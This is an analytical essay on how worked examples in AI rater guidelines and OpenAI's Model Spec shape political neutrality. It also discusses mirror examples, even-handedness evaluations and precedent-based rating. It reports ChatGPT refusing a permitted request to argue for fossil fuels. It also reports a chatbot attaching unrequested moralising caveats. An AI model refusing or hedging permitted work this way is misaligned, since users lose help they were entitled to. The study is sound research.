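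The fossil-fuel example conflicts with another entry in the guidelines, which, according to The Verge, bans "content attempting to influence the political process". If a user asks for an argument for a stricter abortion law, a reviewer could follow the example and accept a persuasive answer, or follow the ban and reject it. The choice may depend on whether the reviewer imagines the user as a student writing an essay or a campaigner writing a leaflet.

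### The refusal that came before publication

In December 2022 Alex Epstein, who has written books defending fossil fuels, asked ChatGPT for ten paragraphs arguing that using more of them would increase human happiness. ChatGPT refused and said that promoting fossil fuels went against its programming, according to The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk warns there's great danger in training AI to lie*. The College Fix's *Professor calls ChatGPT woke parrot* reproduces Musk's warning, which is dated 24 December. According to the blog Chicago Boyz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Epstein that the refusal was "unintended" and that it would take time to get such things right. The blog's author later repeated the request for the post *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, and ChatGPT refused again.

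The guidelines are dated July 2022, but Kopytoff writes that OpenAI updated them in December, shortly after releasing ChatGPT, because of what it had learned from the launch. The sample request and Epstein's both contain the phrase "using more fossil fuels". The guidelines also describe the user's request in the past tense ("asked"), as though it were a real event. These details suggest that OpenAI wrote the example in response to the incident.

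The reporting doesn't prove that the incident prompted OpenAI to write the fossil fuel example. Kopytoff gives no day for the update, and the incident became news only around Christmas, so the revision could have come first. The example could date from July, before ChatGPT existed. Fox News also reported that ChatGPT listed ten benefits of fossil fuels for its reporters in December and refused the same request later. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so a single answer or refusal isn't enough to determine which instructions its raters had. The Verge described the publication of the guidelines as an apparent response to right-wing criticism, but that concerns why OpenAI released them, not why it wrote the example.

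The day after OpenAI published the guidelines, the blogger Boucher (2023) tested the fossil fuel example in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide*. ChatGPT wrote the argument, but first said that it could not take a position on a controversial issue. It ended by mentioning pollution, climate change and health, and advised looking for sustainable alternatives. Boucher asked what these statements were if not qualifiers.

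This was one person's test, but it shows that a chatbot can still do what an explicit, public worked example forbids. OpenAI may not yet have trained the model on ratings that followed the example. Alternatively, a reviewer could have rewarded the opening disclaimer because the guidelines also tell reviewers not to let the chatbot affiliate with one side, even though the fossil-fuel example counts the disclaimer as a fault. Reviewers could have raised such conflicts with OpenAI, which said it met them weekly to answer questions and clarify its guidance.

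### From reviewer guidelines to the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI intended the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for researchers and data labelers, and took parts of it from documents it had already used for training with human feedback. The draft's examples were therefore meant as worked examples for raters.

The Model Spec's role has since become less clear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the Spec's primary audience is human and lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. The list doesn't mention raters, and the leaked Project Lily guides show that raters also work from separate documents, so any effect of the current Spec's examples on ratings has to be inferred. The examples are still worth studying because OpenAI has explained what it wants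 from them, which companies seldom do for the examples in their rater guidelines.

According to the March account, the examples are short and few. Most show a compliant and a non-compliant answer, often to a hard prompt near a "decision boundary", where a small change in the request would change the right answer. OpenAI wants to use them to make difficult conflicts explicit and take "a clear stance" on how to resolve them. They are also meant to show the desired tone, which is hard to describe in prose.

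An example that serves both purposes is harder to interpret. If the good answer resolves a conflict and also opens cheerfully, a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the cheerfulness is required. The question writers studied by Parmar and colleagues copied incidental wording from their samples, and raters may do the same with tone.

OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs case law to settle the rest. The examples are the closest thing in the Spec to case law, although OpenAI invents both the case and the decision, as Macaulay did. The comparison to a constitution is more convincing on how rules change. OpenAI argues that publishing its rules makes it change them openly, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) mentions a public log of changes. Readers can therefore find out that OpenAI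 has replaced an example, which Apple's raters could do only by comparing versions.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also puts commentary that doesn't directly instruct the model in separate blocks, much as a lawyer separates a judge's ruling from remarks made in passing. It also contains "red-line principles", which apply to every use of the models. According to the March account, these include a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise covers abortion, immigration and guns without needing an example for each.

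### Tobacco, test scores and Independence Day

The March account reprints an example from the Spec in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then provides the plan. The violating answer begins with ethical questions that the user should consider first, and OpenAI faults it for emphasising a need to "ethically justify" the company.

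The example is fairly easy to extend because the fault is identified in the label. A user who wants a business plan for a gun shop, an abortion clinic or a private immigration detention centre should also get one without having to defend the idea. The same reasoning applies to all three businesses, although they offend people on different sides of politics.

Raters may still be unsure how to treat facts that are both practical and moral. A plan for a gun shop might explain how to recognise someone buying a weapon for a person who can't legally own one. That is sound business advice, since the shop could lose its licence, but a rater looking for moralising might mark it down. The compliant tobacco answer mentions regulation, which suggests that a warning is acceptable if it helps the user run the business.

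The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces two examples from the February 2025 version. In one, a user asks for a breakdown of scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, by ethnicity and parents' education. In the good answer, the assistant looks up the figures and gives them, and in the bad one it refuses to help. A rater can infer from this that a sensitive subject is no reason to withhold statistics. The same reasoning would apply to crime rates among immigrants or the race of gun homicide victims. But the example doesn't show how to answer the user's likely next question, which is why the scores differ.

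In the other example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The good answer begins with "Absolutely!", and OpenAI's reason is that it "respects personal choice". By that reasoning, the chatbot should be just as relaxed about celebrating Columbus Day, attending a Pride parade or staying at home on the Fourth of July in protest. But the sample answer also speaks warmly of the holiday, saying that it honours history and lets people appreciate their country's freedoms and opportunities. A rater could conclude that the chatbot should favour patriotism, and would then expect it to be enthusiastic about celebrating the holiday but merely accepting of the protest.

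An example can also affirm a statement that doubles as a political slogan. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, the same version has the model answer yes to "Do Black lives matter?" Hardly anyone disputes the literal statement, but the words are also the name of a movement that many Americans oppose. Raters who read the question literally learn that the chatbot should affirm basic human worth, but those who think of the movement may conclude that it can side with a political cause.

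### The committed Democrat

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI removed most of the detailed advice on style, but Infobae reports that it kept objectivity as a firmer requirement. Users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

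A new example, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (November 2026), applies this to party allegiance. A user who said "I'm a committed Democrat" in an earlier conversation asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to a government agency's reading of the law. In the good answer, GPT (as the Spec now calls the model) says that the decision limits this deference, and that supporters see a check on agencies' power while critics expect weaker regulation and more lawsuits. The bad answer, labeled "silently biases based on implicit context", says that the Court's "conservative majority" has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

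Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the same ruling, under which such users should get both sides' arguments unless they have explicitly requested a partisan view. Clubic also quotes the Spec's wider aim that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

The two answers differ in several ways, so a rater who ignored the label could find at least three faults in the bad one. GPT adapted its answer to the user's politics without saying so, left out the supporters' case, and called the majority conservative. The table shows what each fault would mean for other answers about the same decision.

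| New answer | Fault: silent personalisation | Fault: missing side | Fault: "conservative majority" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican hears only the supporters' case, because of an earlier remark | Bad | Bad | Acceptable |
| A user who has never mentioned politics hears only the critics' case | Acceptable | Bad | Acceptable |
| A Democrat hears both cases and learns that a conservative majority decided | Acceptable | Acceptable | Bad |

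The label suggests that the example is about silent personalisation. Read this way, the example protects Republicans as much as Democrats. The one-sided answer to a user whose politics are unknown would still be wrong, but because of the Spec's general requirement of objectivity, not because of this example.

The phrase "conservative majority" is the most likely to mislead raters. If the user means the Court's best-known ruling on the subject, from 2024, the phrase is accurate, because the majority consisted of the six conservative justices. A rater who thought the phrase was the fault would also mark down answers that mention who decided the Court's recent cases on abortion and guns. Critics of those decisions consider that fact important, so leaving it out would favour the decisions' defenders.

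The example also limits how far raters can extend other examples. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted swearing. A rater might infer that a committed Democrat has likewise accepted a Democratic slant. The Spec prevents this inference by giving its rules different levels of authority. Context can override a guideline about swearing, but only an explicit instruction can override the requirement of objectivity.

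The examples leave other cases unsettled. Infobae describes one in which GPT compares job offers and may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it says so and lets the user correct it. Suppose the committed Democrat wants help choosing between two county council candidates. For many voters, party is as relevant to that choice as working hours are to a job. The job example suggests that GPT should say it remembers the user's party and take it into account, while the Supreme Court example suggests leaving it out. A reader could reconcile them by noting that the first involves using context openly and the second using it silently, but neither deals with a request for help with voting.

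### Answers that are right for too many reasons

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks many of the Spec's examples avoid the difficult cases. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025) calls this the document's biggest general flaw. The examples often describe the "most convenient world", where several considerations lead to the same answer and any of them might have been enough. In a review of the October 2026 version, Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the new examples, saying they fail to teach a model or reader what to do in "actually difficult cases".

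In the SAT example, the figures are public, the user asked for them, they are useful to researchers, and a refusal would protect nobody. These are all reasons to answer, so a rater can't tell from the example what to do when one of them is missing, for instance when the only figures come from an unreliable source.

Mowshowitz also objects to the Democrat example. The bad answer is obviously wrong, because being a committed Democrat doesn't amount to asking for biased coverage, and Mowshowitz worries about what a model might infer from being warned against it. Mowshowitz also criticizes an example in which a user asks GPT to order chicken pad Thai, and GPT has seen in an old order confirmation that the user has a severe peanut allergy. The good answer mentions the allergy and offers to add a note before ordering. Mowshowitz agrees with that answer but finds the case strange, because pad Thai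 normally comes with crushed peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it from just any nearby restaurant.

OpenAI says in the March account that its examples should avoid "extraneous ambiguity or complexity" so that the main conflict and its intended resolution are clear, and that they don't need to resemble full conversations. This is sensible advice because realistic conversations contain dozens of details, and a rater could mistake any of them for the reason behind the verdict. The pad Thai example is poor by this standard because its dish is odd, regardless of whether the ruling is right.

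But a simple example can still address a hard question. Macaulay's pair of spring-gun examples was short, yet it settled a real doubt. A sentence about the Democrat and the county council would be just as short and would put two of the Spec's principles in conflict. OpenAI's wish for clarity therefore doesn't answer Mowshowitz's criticism, which is that the company often falls short of its own standard of using hard prompts and difficult conflicts.

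An obvious example can still be useful if models get it wrong. The fossil-fuel request also looks easy, since the user wanted a standard debating-club argument, but ChatGPT refused it. The Democrat example may likewise address a fault OpenAI has seen in its models. If so, it would correct that fault but offer little guidance on similar cases.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can learn in training to produce the right outputs "for unintended reasons" and then behave wrongly in new situations. Examples in which several reasons lead to the same answer make this more likely, because a model that relies on the wrong reason still gets the answer right.

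### Whether wider tests fill the gap

OpenAI supplements the examples with broader evaluations, which it says cover more of the unusual cases. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The tests also check whether models interpret the Spec as OpenAI intended. The company reports that compliance has improved from one model to the next, although a small part of the improvement comes from testing older models against newer rules. For politics, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes work on tests based on how people use ChatGPT, because most users don't ask it multiple-choice questions about its beliefs.

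Outside researchers have also tested compliance. *SpecEval* (2025) generated prompts for more than 100 statements in developers' specifications, tried them on 16 models from six developers and used language models to judge the answers. Compliance gaps reached 20%. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke an instruction to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. The result supports Boucher's observation that publishing a rule doesn't ensure the chatbot follows it, but it doesn't show whether a shortage of hard examples caused the gaps.

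Evaluations could catch misunderstandings that the examples left open, such as GPT leaving a conservative majority out of every answer about the Supreme Court. But each test needs a standard for a correct answer. On a contested question like this one, someone at OpenAI has to decide whether GPT should mention the majority, and that decision is in effect another worked example. Moving the hard cases from the Spec to a test suite lets OpenAI cover many more of them, but it still has to take a position on each.

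### Why hard examples take a side

Suppose that OpenAI wants to add an example on abortion. It could choose among these questions:

- How many weeks into pregnancy does Texas allow abortion?
- Write an argument for banning abortion.
- Do abortion bans save lives?

In the first example, the good answer states the law. Nobody on either side objects, so a rater learns almost nothing from it about contested questions. In the second, the good answer makes the argument, as in the fossil-fuel example. This settles whether the chatbot should add the other side's case, which raters might disagree about.

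The third question is the hardest because the answer depends on whose lives count. A sample answer of "yes" would include fetuses, while one that discusses only the deaths of pregnant women would exclude them. The best choice is probably to explain that the answer depends on the moral status of the fetus and describe both views. Some opponents of abortion would object even to that, because they think the humanity of the fetus is no more open to debate than the humanity of a slave. Under the 2022 guidelines, the chatbot must never defend slavery in its own voice, but it should describe viewpoints on abortion. That distinction is a moral judgement, though one most Americans would accept.

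Easy examples therefore give raters little guidance on contested questions, while hard ones tend to take a side. In the SAT example, reporting the scores is easy, but explaining the differences between groups would require deciding how much weight to give to poverty, schools, family life and bias in the test. A rater could then apply that choice to explanations of crime or unemployment.

The dilemma is less severe for examples about how to answer, such as the fossil-fuel, tobacco and Democrat ones, than for examples about which view is right. Each of those three settles a real or possible disagreement about caveats, moral questions or personalisation, and a company can apply the same ruling to the left and the right. "Do Black lives matter?" is closer to an example about which view is right, as is xAI's demand for a hard yes on racism against white people. Such examples can be correct, but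 raters can't tell from them which other views count as settled.

### Whether examples about how to answer stay neutral

Examples about how to answer can be even-handed between parties and still favour some people over others. The tobacco ruling treats the gun shop and the abortion clinic alike. But some people believe that anyone who helps a harmful business shares responsibility for the harm, and that an adviser should raise this. The ruling rejects that belief in both cases. The Volokh Conspiracy makes a similar point about the Spec as a whole, calling it "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and citing its rules on violent extremism, hateful content and self-harm. Many people would want those rules, so a lack of neutrality isn't always a defect.

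The fossil-fuel ruling has a different weakness, which is that the only request in its example comes from the side that had complained. Its reasoning applies to both sides, so a user who wants an argument for banning fossil fuels should also get one without qualifiers. But a reviewer who knew about the dispute could conclude that OpenAI wanted to stop annoying conservatives, and might enforce the ruling more strictly for requests from the right.

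A rule that removes caveats from both sides can also have uneven effects because of the facts of an issue. An argument for more fossil fuels loses its caveat about climate change, which is well-established science, while an argument for banning them loses one about the cost of energy, which is a serious matter but depends more on forecasts and policy. The rule can still be fair to the users, since they asked for advocacy. But people who later read the text without knowing about the request may come away less well informed in one case than in the other.

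*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable, and looks for approximations instead. Stray (2025), a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a measurable approximation called "maximum equal approval" in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

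To use invented figures for the Supreme Court example, if 85% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans thought the good answer included their perspective fairly, the answer would fail the test despite presenting both sides. A rewritten answer that 72% of each party approved of would pass, and would be preferable to a vaguer one that 50% of each approved of. The test could also show whether "restoring judicial responsibility", the supporters' phrase in OpenAI's sample, sounds like a fair summary to one party and a slogan to the other.

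Stray's test depends on who counts as a side. On the tobacco plan, Democrats and Republicans might approve equally while most people who object to helping harmful businesses disapproved, and a survey that recorded only party would not show this. The test also measures whether people feel fairly represented, so it works better for the Supreme Court answer than for the SAT scores, which should stay the same however many people dislike them.

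## Ways to limit how far an example reaches

A company that wants to settle hard cases on contested questions has to accept that some of its examples will favor one side. It can still limit how much each one affects other rulings. It could show the same ruling on both sides of a dispute, give different raters different examples, tell raters which past cases govern an answer, or keep current disputes out of the guidelines.

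### A mirror pair on abortion

A mirror example applies the same reasoning to the opposite political side. The two invented examples below deal with the kind of plea that ended the bad answer on the gun page.

| | Pro-life request | Pro-choice request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a short speech for a ban on abortion after 12 weeks. | Write a short speech against a ban on abortion after 12 weeks. |
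| Good answer | "At 12 weeks a fetus has fingers, toes and a beating heart. The law should protect those who cannot speak for themselves." | "Some women learn only after 12 weeks that something is wrong. The law should not take the decision from them." |
| Bad answer | The same speech, followed by "Before you give this speech, please think of the women it would hurt." | The same speech, followed by "Before you give this speech, please think of the children who will never be born." |
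| Ground | The user wanted a speech, not advice on whether to give it. The last sentence is the only fault. | The same |
| Range | Requests for one side's case, on any topic | The same |

The good and bad answers in each column differ by one sentence, so a rater can find the fault. A rater who saw only the pro-life column might still conclude that the company wants to shield conservative arguments from criticism, but the pro-choice column makes that much less plausible. Raters could learn from Surge AI's gun examples where help becomes dangerous, but not whether a rule applies equally to left and right.

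Mirror examples take up twice the space, and someone has to decide what the opposite request is. The opposite of a speech for a 12-week abortion ban could be a speech against that ban or a speech for a right to abortion until birth. Many people who oppose the ban would also reject the second speech. Using that speech in the pair would present a moderate position on one side and an extreme one on the other, even if both requests received the same ruling.

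### Anthropic's paired requests

No published experiment appears to have given raters mirror examples and measured the effect on their ratings. The closest test is one Anthropic published in November 2025, which gives finished chatbots paired requests from opposing political sides. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 American political topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and summaries of the evidence.

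An AI grader reads both answers and judges whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. In the first round, scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 89% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%.

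Newer Claude models have scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for three more models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That machine-run site tried 36 prompt pairs of its own on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic found the answers even-handed in 34 to 36 of them. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate between about 82% and 98%, so the test is too small to confirm or contradict the 99%.

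Even-handedness is partly a matter of judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement between the models to pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs, but Claude failed them because the other answer made a real argument. A company that writes mirror examples for human raters would need to decide whether such pairs should pass.

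The grader also compares the two answers with each other, not with a fixed standard. A chatbot that added a plea to both abortion speeches would probably pass, even though the mirror pair marks both answers as bad. The test can therefore show that a chatbot applies a ruling to only one side, but not whether the ruling is good.

Many political questions have no opposite request either. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) describes one such question from The Washington Post's test. It concerned Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that lets companies and unions spend freely on political campaigns. OpenAI's model supported revisiting the decision, while other models gave several views. In the same test, Claude often gave only left-leaning arguments and never only right-leaning ones, although Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) had reported even-handedness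 scores of 95% and 96% for its models two months earlier.

Direct questions may also be closer to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that users more often asked where candidates stood on an issue than whom to vote for.

Campbell Brown, who runs the evaluation company Forum AI, complained that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework", according to The Straits Times. The complaint applies to this test, since a Claude model grades Claude. But Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test with another grader. Forum AI also used a model of its own to grade chatbots.

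### When the facts favour one side

Mirror examples can mislead raters about questions that evidence has settled. Suppose a user asks whether abortion causes breast cancer. Large studies have found no such link, so the right answer is no. A rater who has learned from them that both sides deserve the same treatment may prefer an answer that presents the link as an open question. Treating the two sides alike would then favour the one with weaker evidence.

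Anthropic's test carries a similar risk, because the grader checks whether the two answers give comparably strong evidence. If one side has much better evidence, an honest pair of answers could fail. A developer that trained a model to pass would have a reason to pad the weaker case or leave evidence out of the stronger one.

The best reply is to judge both sides on the same ground and let the verdicts differ. For example, the ground "states a falsehood as fact" counts against an answer that says abortion causes breast cancer and against one that says no baby born before 24 weeks survives, since some do. A guideline writer could use these two answers as a mirror pair. But the writer shouldn't search for a matching error on every topic, because raters would learn to expect equal numbers of errors from each side, when on some topics one side makes more.

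Anthropic limits its own rule in roughly this way, asking Claude to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus" and to stay accurate on every topic. The political scientist Andrew Hall, quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, said that on most political questions people have to take the facts and then add their values. Guidelines can state the facts plainly and use a mirror pair for the values.

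Someone still has to draw the line between them, and that can be contentious too. Whether a fetus can feel pain at 12 weeks is a factual question. Most medical bodies say it can't, some researchers disagree, and many voters on each side consider the question settled. A mirror pair doesn't help a rater decide whether that counts as a consensus.

### A random draw for each rater

The second proposal is to show raters different examples, so that they don't all share the slant that any single example will have. Parmar and colleagues, who found that question writers copied the samples in their instructions, advised researchers to keep a growing pool of varied examples and show each worker a different random selection. They did not test this advice, and it concerned people who write questions, not people who rate answers.

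The assumptions from the immigration calculation show how rotation could affect ratings. In that calculation, one example raised the share of raters who chose answer A, which stressed weak enforcement, from 50% to 70%. Suppose that other examples in the pool lower it to 30%, and that each rater sees one example.

| What raters see | Share choosing A | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| The same example, favouring A | 70% | 58% |
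| A random draw from a balanced pool | 50% | 50% |
| A random draw from a pool in which 70% of examples favour A | 58% | 51% |

With the balanced pool, the examples slant different raters in different directions, and these differences average out much as personal opinions do. Some slant remains in a small workforce. If 40 raters each drew one example at random and did the same amount of work, A's overall share would typically be about three percentage points from 50%. The company could avoid this by giving each kind of example to the same number of raters.

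Rotating examples lowers agreement because raters no longer follow the same guidance. Two people who drew opposite examples would agree only 42% of the time. If the company dismissed raters for disagreeing with their colleagues, or used the same gold questions for everyone, some would lose work because of the example they drew. Rotation therefore doesn't suit a company that wants raters to apply one official view. It makes more sense when the company wants to learn what raters themselves think and needs examples only to explain the task.

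Random selection has a more serious weakness, shown in the last row of the table. It passes on whatever slant the pool has, and a slant is harder to notice across 300 examples than in one. Adding earlier work to the pool could make this worse. If raters have favoured answers like A, and the company adds their highest-rated answers, the next raters will draw more examples like A.

Writing and checking hundreds of examples costs far more than writing ten, but it lets the company experiment continuously. If the company records which raters drew which examples, it can compare the ratings of those who saw a given example with the ratings of those who didn't, and remove examples that have unintended effects.

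### Past cases as binding precedents

Guideline writers could also limit an example by adding a sentence or two that state the reason behind it and the cases it covers, as the last two rows of the abortion pair do. Raters may still forget those sentences or read them too broadly, so some researchers have built tools that make people decide, for each new item, which past cases apply.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested such a tool on two tasks. In one, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. In the other, 60 online workers rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some participants ticked the written rules that applied and then made a decision. The others saw the 15 past cases with text most similar to the new item and marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The tool then worked out the decision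 from the verdicts in the chosen precedents. Chen and Zhang also had language models do both versions.

Accuracy here means how often decisions matched those actually made by the community or by people with similar experience of toxic posts. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with precedents than with rules.

| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
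| Toxicity, raters who had also been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

After reading the cases, the people who used precedents also made a free decision, which they could base on anything. In the first four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with rules. Reading the cases was apparently not enough, since the same people's accuracy improved when the tool held them to the precedents they had selected. In AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts is part of the reason. Because the groups were small, the study could have missed a modest benefit from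 reading cases in the other four.

A system like this would make a worked example about the border apply to fewer answers but count for more where it applies. A rater judging an answer about abortion would seldom see the border example, because the texts are too different, and could mark it as not applicable if it appeared. But once the rater accepts it as a precedent, its verdict counts towards the outcome whatever the rater thinks of the answer. In ordinary guidelines, the same example could have a weak influence on every rating.

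The narrowing depends on how the tool finds cases. Chen and Zhang's tool searched for similar text, which mostly means similar topics. The bad answer about rifles would therefore come up for other answers about guns, including ones without a plea, but rarely for an abortion answer that ends in the same kind of plea. A company that wants to match cases by ground would have to label each case with its ground and search by those labels. Participants in the experiment said only whether a case applied, not why, because Chen and Zhang judged that full written arguments would take too much work.

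Higher accuracy here also means closer agreement with past decisions. If a company's earlier raters favoured one party's answers, binding precedents would reproduce that preference more closely than rules would. A single precedent is also an unreliable basis for a decision. When Chen and Zhang simulated searches that returned only one or three cases, accuracy became unpredictable, and in some groups it kept improving until the search returned ten. A page with one immigration example gives raters much less to compare than ten cases would.

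In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build a collection of cases and demonstrate it for legal advice. They gathered 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 lawyers and law students discussed which facts would change how a chatbot should answer. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any players were children and what the advertisers collected. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question that varied one such fact at a time.

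In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and harmful five kinds of answer would be, from a refusal to specific legal advice. If their ratings change between two versions of a case that differ only in what advertisers collect, later raters can see that this fact matters. Macaulay's spring-gun illustrations worked in the same way. The paper describes a procedure but does not test whether the finished collection improves anyone's decisions.

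On political topics, the public step would be the difficult one. Feng and colleagues think a case makes a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome. In an abortion case, people care strongly and want opposite outcomes, so a majority vote would turn one side's view into the precedent. The collection could instead keep a separate verdict for each community, since Feng and colleagues designed the process to work for groups with different values. A company that offers the same chatbot to everyone would then have to choose between those verdicts.

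Supporters of this research hope that cases will make agreement easier. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, says that people may agree about particular cases even when they can't agree on broad principles. That is plausible for the mobile game company. But on contested political questions, people often find it easier to agree on a principle than on how to apply it. Almost everyone accepts the principle "be balanced", for example, but they disagree about whether a particular answer about rifles meets it.

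### Teaching balance with a footbridge

A company could also leave current political disputes out of its examples. Suppose an invented town, Harwick, is deciding whether to ban bicycles from its footbridge. The good answer reports that walkers have had near misses and that the cyclists' other route follows a busy road. The bad answer gives only the walkers' case. Nobody can infer from this example what the company thinks about immigration or abortion. An old dispute would also work, though few are fully settled. A rater could read an example about Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs in 1846 as a comment on tariffs today.

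It is uncertain whether raters would apply the lesson to live disputes. In the experiment by Doroudi and colleagues, workers carried a search method over to unrelated questions, but balance is not a method for finding a correct answer. And if people's idea of political bias is as settled as Wessel and colleagues' results suggest, an example about bicycles may not change it.

The footbridge example also leaves out much of what makes real disputes hard. Raters have to notice when a word is used mainly by one side, and someone who has always said "unborn child" may not think of it as a political term. They also have to know which claims are settled. Without examples of either, raters will rely on their own politics, which matters most when the workforce leans to one side.

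A more detailed invented example would help with some of this. In Harwick, supporters could call the proposal "the safe crossing rule" and opponents "the bike ban". Some walkers could claim that bicycles are damaging the bridge, though engineers have found no damage. The good answer would avoid both names, report the engineers' finding as fact, and leave open whether walkers' safety matters more than cyclists' convenience. Raters would then see an answer that stays balanced on values while stating the evidence firmly, which a simple pair of opposing speeches can't show them.

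A middle course is to name live disputes without giving a sample answer about any of them. Anthropic did this in one of the traits it published from Claude's character training, which lists abortion, gun control and immigration as subjects on which Claude should give information or discuss perspectives without taking sides. The trait is used to train the model, not to instruct raters, but a guideline writer could do the same by putting the footbridge example next to a list of real topics.

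### Split guidelines

Any company that employs raters could test how far an example reaches by randomly giving half the raters that example and the other half a version with the political sides reversed. All the raters would then rate the same answers on topics that neither version mentions.

Two versions of xAI's border example could test whether raters take an example as a political hint. Half the raters would read that an answer is bad because it leaves out critics who want tougher enforcement, and the other half that it is bad because it leaves out critics who want more generous asylum rules. All raters would then compare pairs of answers about abortion and guns, in which one answer makes a conservative case and the other an equally good liberal one. If raters learned only that answers should include critics, both halves would choose the conservative answer about equally often. If they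 took the example as a political hint, the first half would choose it more often than the second.

Suppose each half supplies 200 labels, and the conservative answer wins 70% of them in one half and 30% in the other. The standard error of the 40-point gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval for the gap would run from about 31 to 49 points, so chance could not plausibly explain it. At five minutes per label, all 400 would take about 33 hours of work.

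The effect on topics outside the example would probably be much smaller. If the shares were 55% and 45%, the gap would be 10 points with a standard error of 5, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the company would need about 390 labels from each half if the gap were 10 points, and nearly 1,600 from each half if it were five.

These figures treat every label as independent. If ten people in each half supplied 20 labels apiece, their personal habits would make the result less certain. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person, the standard error in the first example would rise from 4.6 to 7.8 points. Recruiting many raters and asking each for a few labels is better.

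A gap of zero could mean that the examples had no effect on ratings of abortion and gun answers, or that both halves of the raters learned the same lesson from their examples and changed their ratings equally. To tell which, the company needs a third group that sees neither example, and some pairs in which one answer covers both sides and the other doesn't. If both halves prefer the two-sided answer more often than the third group does, the lesson about critics has spread to new topics without a partisan slant.

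The company should also suspend its political gold questions during the test, since raters in both halves could learn the same official answer from them. It can use the ratings for training afterwards, provided the two examples shift ratings by about the same amount in opposite directions.
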